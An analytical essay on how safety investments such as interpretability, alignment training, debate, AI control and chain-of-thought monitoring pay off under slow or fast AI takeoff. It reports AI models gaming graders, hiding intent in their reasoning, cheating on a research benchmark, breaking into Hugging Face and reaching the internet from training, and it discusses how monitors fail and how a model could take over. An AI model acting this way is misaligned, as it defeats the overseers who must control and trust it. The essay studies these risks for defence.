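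In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick out promising neurons. These neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. This auditing use is more relevant to takeoff because developers can't label examples of an aim they don't know a model has.

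### What a partial tool buys

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous hidden aim. It has a tool that flags 80% of such models and 5% of safe ones. If the tool doesn't flag the model, the chance of a hidden aim falls to 2.3%, which is very useful to know but not a guarantee of safety. If the tool was built for weaker models and flags only 20% of dangerous ones at the new level, a clean result tells the lab almost nothing, because it lowers the chance only to 8.6%.

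These numbers are invented, but a real lab would face the same difficulty, because a clean scan looks the same in both cases. The lab must plant hidden aims in models and measure how often the tool finds them to learn which tool it has. Amodei describes such an exercise, in which one team planted a flaw and several others found it, some of them with the help of interpretability. A lab with ten years could repeat the exercise on every generation of models, notice when the detection rate falls, and repair the tool. If it had only one year, it might manage a single round, using planted aims that may not resemble the ones training produces by accident.

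A positive result remains more useful than a negative one when the tool is bad. In the same example, a flag from the good tool raises the chance of a hidden aim from 10% to 64%, and a flag from the bad one still raises it to 31%. Either would be reason enough to stop and investigate. In a fast takeoff, a lab can reasonably use interpretability to raise alarms but shouldn't use it to certify that a model is safe. It must also avoid retraining a flagged model until the flag goes away, since that might remove the sign of the hidden aim without removing the aim itself.

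### What carries over from alignment training

Interpretability can reveal a model's bad aims, but replacing them with good ones takes training. The most encouraging evidence that such training can work broadly comes from Kutasov and colleagues (2026), who experimented on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. It also helped to train models on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

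Training directly on cases like those in the test was less successful, improving scores on that test but not on separate audits. This is a problem for labs that learn from deployment, because the obvious response to a failure is to train the model on similar cases. The experiments suggest that this may fix the observed failure but leave similar ones in place.

OpenAI has reported another success, using reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce it without access to OpenAI's data. They succeeded on the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. The traits improved in subjects the training hadn't covered, scores on alignment tests rose, and the model better resisted prompts to adopt a bad persona. The effect was much weaker on other models. They suspect that their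 synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve. If better models do need better data, a lab in a fast takeoff would have to improve its data as quickly as its models.

Lindsey is more pessimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since they too found that some methods carried over and others didn't. Labs have no way of predicting which methods will carry over, so they have to try each one, which again takes time.

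These experiments all measure whether good behaviour carries over to new situations at roughly the same level of ability, so they tell us less about a model much more capable than any yet tested. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says he thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a median human would want, but he is still very worried about future models. In their debate with Patel, one of the main cruxes between Kokotajlo and Erdil was how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice.

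### Pleasing the grader

A model may behave well only because graders reward it, which is one reason not to rely on today's good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a way to test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

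The run included no safety training, so the result shows what reinforcement learning tends to do by itself, not how a released model behaves. It is still worrying because a model that optimizes for its grader's approval is indistinguishable from a good one until the grader makes mistakes. Graders will make more mistakes as models start doing work that people find hard to judge.

More varied training is a natural remedy because it makes it harder for a model to get by on narrow tricks, but it may not be enough. The mathematical framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

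Suppose, for example, that a lab can run 10,000 practice sessions. If it divides them evenly among ten environments, a trick that works in only one environment can earn rewards in up to 1,000 sessions. With 1,000 environments, the same trick can earn rewards in at most ten. A strategy that works everywhere can earn rewards in all 10,000 sessions either way, so variety gives it a relative advantage. Working out what the grader rewards is one such strategy, and honesty is another if graders reward it consistently. Variety weeds out narrow tricks but doesn't favor either of these strategies over the other. Which one training favors depends on the cases where a grader can be fooled.

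In 2023 Anthropic favoured training models by rewarding the process instead of the outcome. People would approve each step a model took, so it couldn't earn reward by means they didn't understand. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising route to safe systems up to human level and somewhat beyond. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics has come from rewarding outcomes, with a model trying solutions until a computer accepts one. Checking every step would presumably slow this progress, and a lab in a race would be reluctant to do it.

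### Yudkowsky and Irving on scalable oversight

The alternative is better graders, which scalable oversight is supposed to provide. In debate, one such method, two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. A debater supports its answer with smaller claims, its opponent attacks the weakest, and the debater breaks that one down further, until they reach a claim the judge can check without following the whole argument. The method works if lies are harder to defend than the truth.

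Geoffrey Irving is a leading advocate of this research. He has worked at several labs and at Britain's AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organization. In August 2026 he debated Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at a conference. They began by taking turns stating beliefs, each raising a hand to show how strongly he disagreed with the other. Yudkowsky opened by claiming that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align a superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

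The believer's case is more modest than this might suggest. Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Irving co-wrote, says that debate would solve outer alignment, roughly the problem of rewarding what people really want, if three other things were in place:

- good human input, so that the judges' own errors don't mislead the training
- guarantees about exploration, since training can't reward good arguments that a model never tries
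- a solution to obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument is one with a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose a dishonest debater breaks a claim into 100 independent steps, each of which looks 99% likely to be true. The chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the claim is probably false. But the honest debater can't point to a bad step, and any step the judge checks will almost certainly be fine.

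Irving's theoretical work deals with obfuscated arguments partly by requiring that the honest debater know how to answer the claims correctly. Experiments are needed to show whether real models would meet this requirement, and Irving concedes that those run since the original work on obfuscated arguments have been too small to detect the problem reliably. He wants more trials with human participants and datasets designed to provoke it. Until those exist, good results from debate are fairly weak evidence that it would work against a clever, dishonest debater.

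Irving and Yudkowsky don't disagree about whether scalable oversight works now. Irving treats the gaps as research problems that theorems and better experiments can close. Yudkowsky's opening claim was about institutions, and someone who shares it could accept a proof that debate works under certain conditions and still doubt that a lab in a hurry would check whether its own training met those conditions. Takeoff speed matters more to Irving's side of the argument, because extra years should help to close the gaps if they are ordinary research problems. If the institutions are inadequate, extra years help only if somebody uses them to build better institutions.

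### How the bets pay off

If takeoff is slow, interpretability gains the most from the extra time. The work on neurons makes a deep understanding of networks look more achievable than it did when Google DeepMind gave up on it, and a decade of checking tools against successive models could turn a clean result from weak evidence of safety into strong evidence. If takeoff is fast, researchers probably won't reach that deep understanding in time, and the money should go to tools that can detect problems in the next model. Both labs have shifted towards those tools, which is sensible but leaves too little work aimed at the slow case. Universities and companies like Goodfire could do that work fairly cheaply, since much of it doesn't need huge amounts of computing power.

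A lab needs alignment training under both slow and fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, it has time to discover that the training went wrong and try again. In a fast takeoff, the training matters more because each model helps build the next, but the evidence that it will keep working is also weakest. I would spend the next dollar on learning which methods generalise, and spend it soon, because the experiments are quick and every later model could benefit from the results.

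Scalable oversight methods such as debate are easiest to develop in a slow takeoff, while people can still check the outcomes against answers they know. In a fast but continuous takeoff, they might work early on, when models are only moderately better than their overseers. In an abrupt jump, a lab can't extrapolate from the last model, but a proof that honest debaters win would still apply to a model of any size that met its conditions. Nobody has yet shown that even today's models meet those conditions.

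## Monitoring, AI control and automated safety research under slow and fast takeoff

Nobody can yet show that alignment training will keep working on stronger models, so labs also invest in AI control in case a model turns out to be misaligned. If the controls are good enough, a lab can use a model, including for safety research, before it knows whether the model is aligned.

Control is most useful for models of roughly human ability. Much weaker models do little harm but also little research, and people may be unable to contain much stronger ones. The value of control therefore depends on how long models remain near human ability.

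### Whether the human-level stage decides the outcome

During this stage a lab gets its first large supply of capable AI labour and uses it to build whatever comes next. If controlled models can do years of alignment research, people only have to keep the first useful models from causing a disaster in the meantime, rather than work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves. That is much easier, because the monitors can be about as capable as the models they watch.

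The objection is that the worst danger comes later, from systems that these measures can't contain. Christiano told Patel that people would quite likely lose control of their AI at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion. He thinks this could happen even with a system trained entirely inside a data centre, so isolation isn't a lasting solution.

Control also protects a lab much less from a model's bad advice than from its harmful actions. A controlled model might recommend a training method that makes its successor pass every test without giving it good aims. Whether the advice is sabotage or an honest mistake, the model has broken no rule, so the lab could follow it and fail even if its control measures work perfectly.

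The objection is right that control isn't enough, but control is still worth investing in because a lab that loses control of its early models never gets the chance to align the later ones. The benefit depends on how much sound research the lab can finish before this early stage ends.

### Five years or six months

Suppose the lab's human researchers would need another ten years to learn how to align a superintelligence, and controlled AI does the same research ten times faster. If the lab waits for human-level models before building its control measures, it needs four months to get them ready. Four months is slightly less than the time between the Hugging Face break-in in July and OpenAI's description of its new safeguards in November, but the other figures are made up.

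| Length of the human-level stage | Research done if the lab builds controls after the stage begins | Research done if the controls are ready beforehand | The same, if people can check the work at only three times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 47 years' worth | 50 years' worth | 15 years' worth |
| Six months | 20 months' worth | 5 years' worth | 18 months' worth |

In every column, a five-year stage is long enough and a six-month stage is too short. But preparing early triples the research done in the short stage and adds only 7% in the long one. A lab that expects a fast takeoff should therefore have its controls working before it needs them, even though it should expect less from them than it would in a slow takeoff.

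The lab could also lengthen the stage by refusing to build anything stronger until the research is done, which would make its control measures much more valuable. If those measures are ready and checking doesn't slow the research, the lab in the six-month case needs to wait another six months. If people can check work at only three times the old pace, it needs to wait another 34 months. A lab with a good lead might manage the shorter delay alone, but the longer one would almost certainly require rivals to wait too.

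A long stage gives AI control more chances to fail. With a constant 1% risk of a serious failure each month, the chance of at least one is about 6% over six months and 45% over five years. The risk probably wouldn't stay constant, since the lab would learn from failures and near misses if it noticed and survived them.

### Reading a model's reasoning

A model is much easier to supervise when it writes down its thinking, as reasoning models do. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading that text, usually with another AI, for signs of unwanted aims. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using a language model in this way to catch models subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users, and giving up on hard problems. OpenAI thought the method might be one of the few tools available for overseeing superhuman models.

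Pachocki calls monitoring a model's written reasoning OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment carries over to new situations. This bet depends on what training rewards. A model rewarded only for the results of its reasoning has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there, but penalising bad thoughts gives it a reason to stop writing them down. When OpenAI tried such penalties in 2025, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent.

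OpenAI has therefore tried not to train its models on how their reasoning looks. It also hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users, partly to stop rivals from training their own models on it. Pachocki says the bigger reason was to protect the reasoning from pressure to make it presentable.

Chain-of-thought monitoring can miss a bad habit that requires no deliberation, because the habit need not appear in the text. A long and complicated scheme is easier to catch because the model probably has to work it out in writing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025), whose authors also include Pachocki, Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah, gives two reasons to expect this. Transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks because of how they are built. Models also struggle to leave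 information out of their reasoning, even when told to. The paper recommends more research on the method but warns that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed.

By September 2026, OpenAI's tests indicated that it could rely on the method less and less. Pachocki gives three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs, and the use of tools. A lab has to supervise many of these interactions, so it can no longer keep its training cleanly away from the reasoning.
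- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

A lab might reduce the mixing of messages and reasoning by designing its systems to keep them further apart. The other two changes are harder to avoid because they come with greater ability, and they weaken both of Korbak's reasons for optimism. A model that can manipulate its written reasoning can more easily leave things out of it. A model that reasons better without writing needs to write for fewer tasks, so it might eventually be able to plan a scheme that once took pages of written reasoning without writing anything down.

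If so, how many years the method lasts will depend on how fast AI progresses. Suppose it stays useful for three more generations of models. That is three years if labs produce a generation every year, but six months if they produce one every two months. The method is also likely to be weakest near the end of the human-level stage, when the models most need watching.

Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to repair some of the damage, for example by training monitors that have access to a network's internal activity as well as its text. He also expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. That would make monitoring an unusual safety investment, because its failure would slow the takeoff, though only at labs that agreed to be limited by it.

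*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a post in which Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the company ask other labs to agree that developers should show their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would be on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help decide when a model has reached a threshold. This seems sensible, because pre-training aims to improve prediction, and better pre-training is one of the things making models harder to monitor. But OpenAI has left open where the threshold lies and what a lab must do to pass, and whether the check ever stops a lab will depend on those details.

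### What OpenAI's monitoring did in 2026

OpenAI's incidents since July provide some evidence of how monitoring works outside a planned experiment. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July also hacked four services that OpenAI didn't name. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was its staff's use of frontier models and its frontier reinforcement learning runs. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

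After the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold.

OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring. The first screen uses little computing power and now checks a model's internal activity at every step of its output. Automated investigators then examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power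 as the work it monitors. A rival that skipped it would save that money, but the cost is small compared with that of stopping frontier training for weeks.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI's new monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocking.

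The monitors worked quickly, but the response was slow. The August rule seems to have called for a much earlier stop. The delay apparently did little harm in this case, but an agent that works ten times as fast as a person could do 25 hours of human work in that time.

OpenAI has since automated most of the response. A research job now stops automatically if the monitors find that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system also halts the output if it breaks down, and it doesn't rely on researchers to build a stop function into their programs.

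If detection still took 15 minutes, a repeat of the September incident would last about 16 minutes instead of 150. OpenAI is trying to cut the 35 seconds to zero, but faster detection would now help far more. The company has had 10,000 agents work together on a single mathematics problem, and in 15 minutes that many agents would do 2,500 agent-hours of work.

The incidents are good evidence that monitoring can limit the damage from a failure. They are weaker evidence that it would work in a fast takeoff, because OpenAI found important gaps only after models had got through them, and needed more than four months to reach its present arrangements. That delay is acceptable if the human-level stage lasts five years, but it would take up most of a six-month stage. OpenAI can also report only the incidents it has noticed, so outsiders can't tell what share of the misbehaviour its monitors catch.

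OpenAI's November document on managing frontier risk puts containment first because the company doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research. 日本時事新聞 reports that when employees start using a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, and on filters and monitoring, so it tests both alignment and how easy the model is to monitor before allowing this wider use.

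A lab that wants AI to do much of its research has a reason to give it access to the lab's code and systems early, since that access makes an automated researcher more useful. The pressure to do so would be greatest in a fast takeoff. A lab could resist it by building more of what the researcher needs inside a sealed environment, which is expensive but can be done in advance.

### An experiment in automated safety research

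Control buys time for AI to help with alignment, which is worth little unless AI can do the work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an encouraging experiment from April. Its subject was weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A weak model acts as teacher, and a stronger model trains on the teacher's answers, mistakes included. The question is how much of the stronger model's ability this brings out. The experiment measured

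share of the gap recovered = (P − P_weak) / (P_best − P_weak)

where P is how well the stronger model performs after this training, P_weak is the teacher's own performance, and P_best is how well the stronger model does when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60% and the best possible result was 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97% would mean 79.4%.

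Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%, for about $18,000. They came up with their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared results on a forum. People chose the problem, designed the scoring and gave each copy a vague direction to start in. Without those directions, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than three times as much as the researchers. Giving them a fixed procedure also made them do worse.

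The comparison somewhat favors the AI, which worked for 800 hours, or 100 eight-hour days. The two researchers had 14 days and weren't inventing new methods. But the AI cost only $22 an hour, and at that price a lab can buy far more hours of work than it could get by hiring alignment researchers. The result therefore supports the claim that AI makes this kind of research cheap more strongly than the claim that AI is better at it than human researchers.

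It is less clear how widely the AI's discoveries apply. On problems it hadn't worked on, its best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The runner-up recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. All these results came from small models, the larger with about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance.

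Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the larger model's judgements poorly, and one failed attempt doesn't prove that such methods can't work at full size. But the 97% result came from two small models, and nobody yet knows how much of it a lab could use.

The AI also tried to cheat. On the mathematics problems, one copy found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer every time. The researchers caught this and other tricks and disqualified the results. But they had not predicted any of the tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the AI found others.

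### Why fast takeoff makes the research harder to trust

Automated safety research would help in a slow takeoff, but people could do much of the work themselves. In a fast takeoff, human researchers would quickly fall behind AI progress unless AI sped up their work too. This is why labs that expect AI to improve itself emphasize automated alignment research so heavily.

The same speed makes the results harder to check. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from producing ideas to evaluating them. For example, suppose AI proposes 100 alignment methods, of which 10 work. All 10 pass a quick test on small models, but so do a fifth of the other 90, which leaves the lab with 28 promising methods, 18 of which don't work. A trial on a full-size model would expose those 18. If the lab can run only one such trial at a time and each takes two weeks, testing all 28 methods takes 56 weeks.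 The lab can easily do that in a five-year stage, but in a six-month stage it can test only 13 and has to ignore the other 15 or use them untested.

More computing power would let it run several trials at once, but none of them would show that a method works on the next model.

Scoring the results is a harder problem. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could calculate how much of the gap the AI had recovered, but people supervising a superhuman model often won't have those answers. Anthropic chose this research problem because it had a single objective score, and says most alignment problems are much less tidy. In a fast takeoff, progress may therefore be quickest on the alignment problems that are easiest to score, which aren't necessarily the most important.

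For now, Wen and colleagues can understand the AI's ideas, and checking them took far less time than thinking of them would have. They expect that if labs reward only results, AI will produce what they call "alien science", which people can use but can't follow. They suggest training AI to make its research understandable. A lab would also want to read an automated researcher's reasoning to check whether it matches the conclusions the system reports, but OpenAI finds that it can rely less on reading models' reasoning.

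AI could also do some of the checking. Anthropic hopes better weak-to-strong methods will make it possible to train AI to judge research that has no simple score. This is a bit circular, since the lab would have to trust the method before relying on the AI's judgements. A lab can partly get around this by testing its automated researchers and reviewers on problems to which it secretly knows the answers, including some that contain convincing mistakes. Good results would justify trusting the system with similar problems, but not with problems far beyond any that people have solved.

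Building a good collection of test problems and learning which small-model results also hold for full-size models both take human time. They cost little compared with training a frontier model, and a lab can start on them now. If it waits until AI is producing alignment research faster than anyone can read it, the people who could have written the test problems will be busy trying to keep up with that research.

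## Which scenario extra safety work should target

A lab with a limited safety budget can't prepare equally well for every takeoff. In deciding which to prioritize, it should consider both how likely each one is and how many other people will be working on the same problem. Cotton-Barratt and Ord take this into account and conclude that direct technical research should mostly aim at a fast takeoff, even if a slow one is more likely. But they also conclude that people who choose strategy, such as which kinds of AI to build, should try to make a slow takeoff more likely.

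### Why the less likely scenario can come first

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slow takeoff to attract far more safety work. People would see the problem coming, and public support might match or exceed that for work on climate change. They think this could produce hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. Researchers would also know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. In a fast takeoff, most of the work would have to be finished before the takeoff began, so each extra researcher would matter more.

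Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turns this reasoning into a formula for a related choice, between preparing for AI that comes soon and AI that comes later. He starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. Suppose it might take anywhere from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years to solve, and each tenfold range in between is equally likely to contain the true figure. Then each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. In other words, the benefit grows with the logarithm of total effort, and the value of one more unit of work on a scenario is proportional to

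p × n / r

where p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and r is the total effort the problem will receive before anyone needs the solution.

The same formula works for takeoff speed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a fast takeoff, with 1,000 researcher-years of safety work, and an 80% chance of a slow one, with 50,000. If today's work is equally relevant to both, an extra researcher-year is worth 0.2/1,000 in the fast case and 0.8/50,000 in the slow case, which makes it worth 12.5 times as much in the fast case. The two values are equal only if the probability of a fast takeoff is about 2%. Even Erdil, the more sceptical of the two forecasters who debated in November, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion well above that.

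The fast case's 12.5-fold advantage applies only to the next researcher-year. The advantage shrinks as work moves to the fast case, and it disappears once that case has 12,500 researcher-years, a quarter as many as the slow case. So the argument supports spending on both scenarios roughly in proportion to their odds. It favours the fast case so heavily in this example only because that case starts with so few researcher-years.

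Estimates collected by Cotton-Barratt show how uncertain the answer is. He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the following 50. Their median estimates were that the earlier scenario was 0.22 times as likely, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later one would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives about 3 to 1 in favour of preparing for the earlier scenario. But combining the lowest estimate of each term gives about 8 to 1 against, and combining the highest gives about 150 to 1 in favour. The 0.22 also looks much too low now, since the 20 years end in 2035.

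He also warns that the result depends heavily on assuming that benefit grows with the logarithm of effort. If it grew with the square root instead, the 12.5 in the invented example would fall to about 1.8.

His second model assumes that today's work attracts more work later. If the field grows exponentially, raising the total by 1% now leaves it 1% higher whenever the solution is needed. Having less time then no longer makes extra work more valuable, and its value depends mainly on how little work each problem has had so far. Under this model, the median estimates favour the later scenario by about 1.5 to 1. This suggests dividing the budget by type of work, with direct research aimed at the more urgent scenario and recruitment or training aimed at the later one, which leaves time for them to produce results.

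Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes a similar division. It compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045, and predicts that later automation will bring a slower takeoff. To reduce the risk of an AI takeover, it recommends that experienced people who can start immediately focus on 2027 and that funders focus on dates nearer 2035. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well by 2027 because new projects take time to grow and new researchers take time to train.

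### Why strategy can't assume a fast takeoff

A researcher choosing between two technical projects can often assume a fast takeoff without much harm, because neither project changes how likely a fast takeoff is. A strategic decision might change that likelihood, so assuming a fast takeoff leaves out one of the decision's main effects.

In the invented example, suppose each tenfold increase in safety work adds ten percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. The slow case gets fifty times as much work, so its chance of a good outcome is about 17 points higher. A policy that cuts the probability of a fast takeoff by half a point therefore adds about 0.085 points to the overall chance of a good outcome. An extra 100 researcher-years of work on the fast case adds about the same, 0.083 points. But someone who assumed a fast takeoff would estimate the benefit of the research at five times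 its true value and the benefit of the policy at zero.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of neuromorphic AI, which is modeled on the brain. It would probably be hard to understand and control, so anyone sure of a fast takeoff would want to avoid it. But the same opacity might make it harder for the AI to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff is so much better that people should perhaps prefer the opaque design. Opacity now seems less of an obstacle to self-improvement, because labs are automating AI research with neural networks that they don't fully understand either. The example still shows that planning for a fast takeoff and trying to make one less likely can lead to opposite advice.

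They also worried that drawing attention to the power of recursive self-improvement might encourage people to build it. Some safety work now carries the same risk. OpenAI's automated researcher, for example, would speed up capabilities research as well as alignment, so the decision to build it isn't purely technical.

The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open a strategy of this kind, which he calls "plan C". Companies that take alignment seriously would race to build dangerous AI well before anyone else, pause to make it safe, and release it just before less careful companies caught up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is much the same as an openly domineering plan to win the race, because in both, people who believe they are the good guys speed up to get ahead of the bad guys. He prefers actions that would make the world better if everyone took them,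 and plan C fails this test because rivals can use the same reasoning.

Plan C's value depends on how much of the race would happen without it. Suppose the lead allowed an extra 500 researcher-years of safety work in the fast case. In the invented example, racing would cancel out that benefit if it raised the probability of a fast takeoff from 20% to just over 22%. Plan C looks much better if less careful companies would start a fast takeoff at about the same time anyway.

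Alignment research and efforts to slow AI down also compete for the same money. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated which should get more, revising their statements in private until neither wanted to change anything else. They convinced each other on many points and ended up much closer together. This is mild evidence for funding a mixture of the two, as one would expect if both have diminishing returns.

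### What industry will do anyway

In a slow takeoff, the total amount of safety work is only a rough guide to where an extra researcher would be useful, because some problems will get much more attention than others. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*. He writes that safety researchers are in an odd collaboration with the much larger number of people who will later have to align powerful systems. Choosing a project therefore requires predicting which problems will be obvious, to whom, and when.

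He applies this to scalable oversight. Companies will naturally use their existing models to help judge a new model's answers, and debate is a fairly obvious next step. He came to see Christiano's and Irving's work on such methods as an attempt to find out how well methods that people would use anyway could work if taken further. The simple versions don't need much outside help, but it is less clear that companies will push the methods to their limits or notice where they fail.

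This can change the result of the worked example a lot. Suppose a problem accounts for a tenth of the possible benefit in a slow takeoff but gets only 500 of the 50,000 researcher-years. An extra researcher-year on it is worth 0.8 × 0.1/500, which is ten times as much as an average year of work on the slow case. The advantage of working on the fast case then falls from a factor of 12.5 to 1.25. A well-chosen project for a slow takeoff can therefore be almost as good as a typical project for a fast one.

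OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports Shlegeris's prediction about what industry will do. The company rebuilt its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which made the work urgent. Labs are less likely to respond this way to problems that cause no visible incident, such as obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find, or the difficulty of recognising a model that behaves well only until it can take over. These problems are therefore good targets for extra safety work. Long-term interpretability research is another, now that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both moved towards work with quicker results.

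### Reasons to doubt the argument

Work on the fast case may be nearly useless if that case is hopeless. Extra research might do very little until the total passed some threshold that 1,000 researcher-years couldn't reach. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay asked whether their argument depends on how optimistic one is about alignment in each scenario. Someone replied that it does, but that the adjustment should be modest because none of the arguments about the problem's difficulty are very robust.

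That is reasonable for anyone who is very unsure. If a tenfold increase in effort did only a fifth as much good in the fast case as in the slow one, the fast case would still be favored by 2.5 to 1. But MIRI is less unsure, and if solving alignment takes generations of research, extra work might achieve little in either case. The money should then go to preventing or delaying superintelligence. Hopelessness about fast takeoff is therefore a reason to direct less research at it and do more to make it less likely.

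Early work may also address the wrong problems. An earlier Global Priorities Project essay on when to do different kinds of work on existential risk calls this nearsightedness. The further in the future a danger is, the less people know about what will help. A fast takeoff could start soon and still quickly produce systems very unlike today's. If today's work is a tenth as useful in the fast case as in the slow one, the advantage in the invented example falls from 12.5:1 to 1.25:1, and the break-even probability rises from 2% to about 17%.

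The discount should vary by project. It might need to be even larger for research on a quirk of one current model, but much smaller for controls for the first near-human models or a proof about debate. These differences are a better guide to choosing fast-takeoff projects than a single average discount.

If AI could do a lot of sound safety work in a few months, the fast case would also be less neglected than the count of researcher-years implies. Adding 9,000 researcher-years of AI work to the fast case alone would reduce the ratio from 12.5 to 1.25. But a slow takeoff would have such AI too, and for longer, so the gap might not close at all. Whether it does depends on how much of the AI's work people can check before they need it.

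The formula also treats survival as equally valuable in every scenario. Forethought disagrees, since a rushed transition might avoid an AI takeover but leave a few people in control of everything. It estimates that, assuming no AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more if AI research is fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, but says the estimates are so rough that it could have reversed the order on another day. If the same difference held between slow and fast takeoffs, it would barely affect a 12.5-to-1 advantage for the fast case, but would turn a 1.25-to-1 advantage into a slight one for the slow case.

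In November 2026, Smith wrote that he was increasingly sceptical that takeoff was the right focus for discussions of AI safety. Almost every such conversation he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether slowing AI down would prevent an intelligence explosion.

He has a point, because a lot of harm doesn't require an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without one, and criminals can use a model to attack a hospital however fast AI progresses. A lab that waited to invest in safety until it knew whether an explosion would happen would neglect these dangers. But takeoff speed still affects how early a lab must build its controls and whether it can rely on learning from released models.

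### The bets side by side

In this table, a slow takeoff means that AI progresses continuously from roughly human level to far beyond it over several years. A fast takeoff takes a year or less. Each entry gives the value of a bet and the main assumption behind it.

| Safety bet | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience | High, if institutions use the time to install defences | Moderate against misuse, if defences are already in place; little more than delay against a misaligned superintelligence |
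| Learning from deployed models | High, if early failures are visible and survivable | Low, unless the lab can delay the next model |
| Alignment training | High, if labs notice failures and try again | Potentially very high, if good behaviour carries over to much stronger models |
| Scalable oversight | High, if people test it while they can still check the answers | Moderate, if models are only somewhat better than their overseers |
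| Interpretability | High, if the tools keep working as models grow | Moderate as an alarm, if someone acts on it; low as proof of safety |
| Monitoring and AI control | High, if labs find and repair gaps between failures | High at first, if the controls are ready and models stay near human ability long enough to do useful research |
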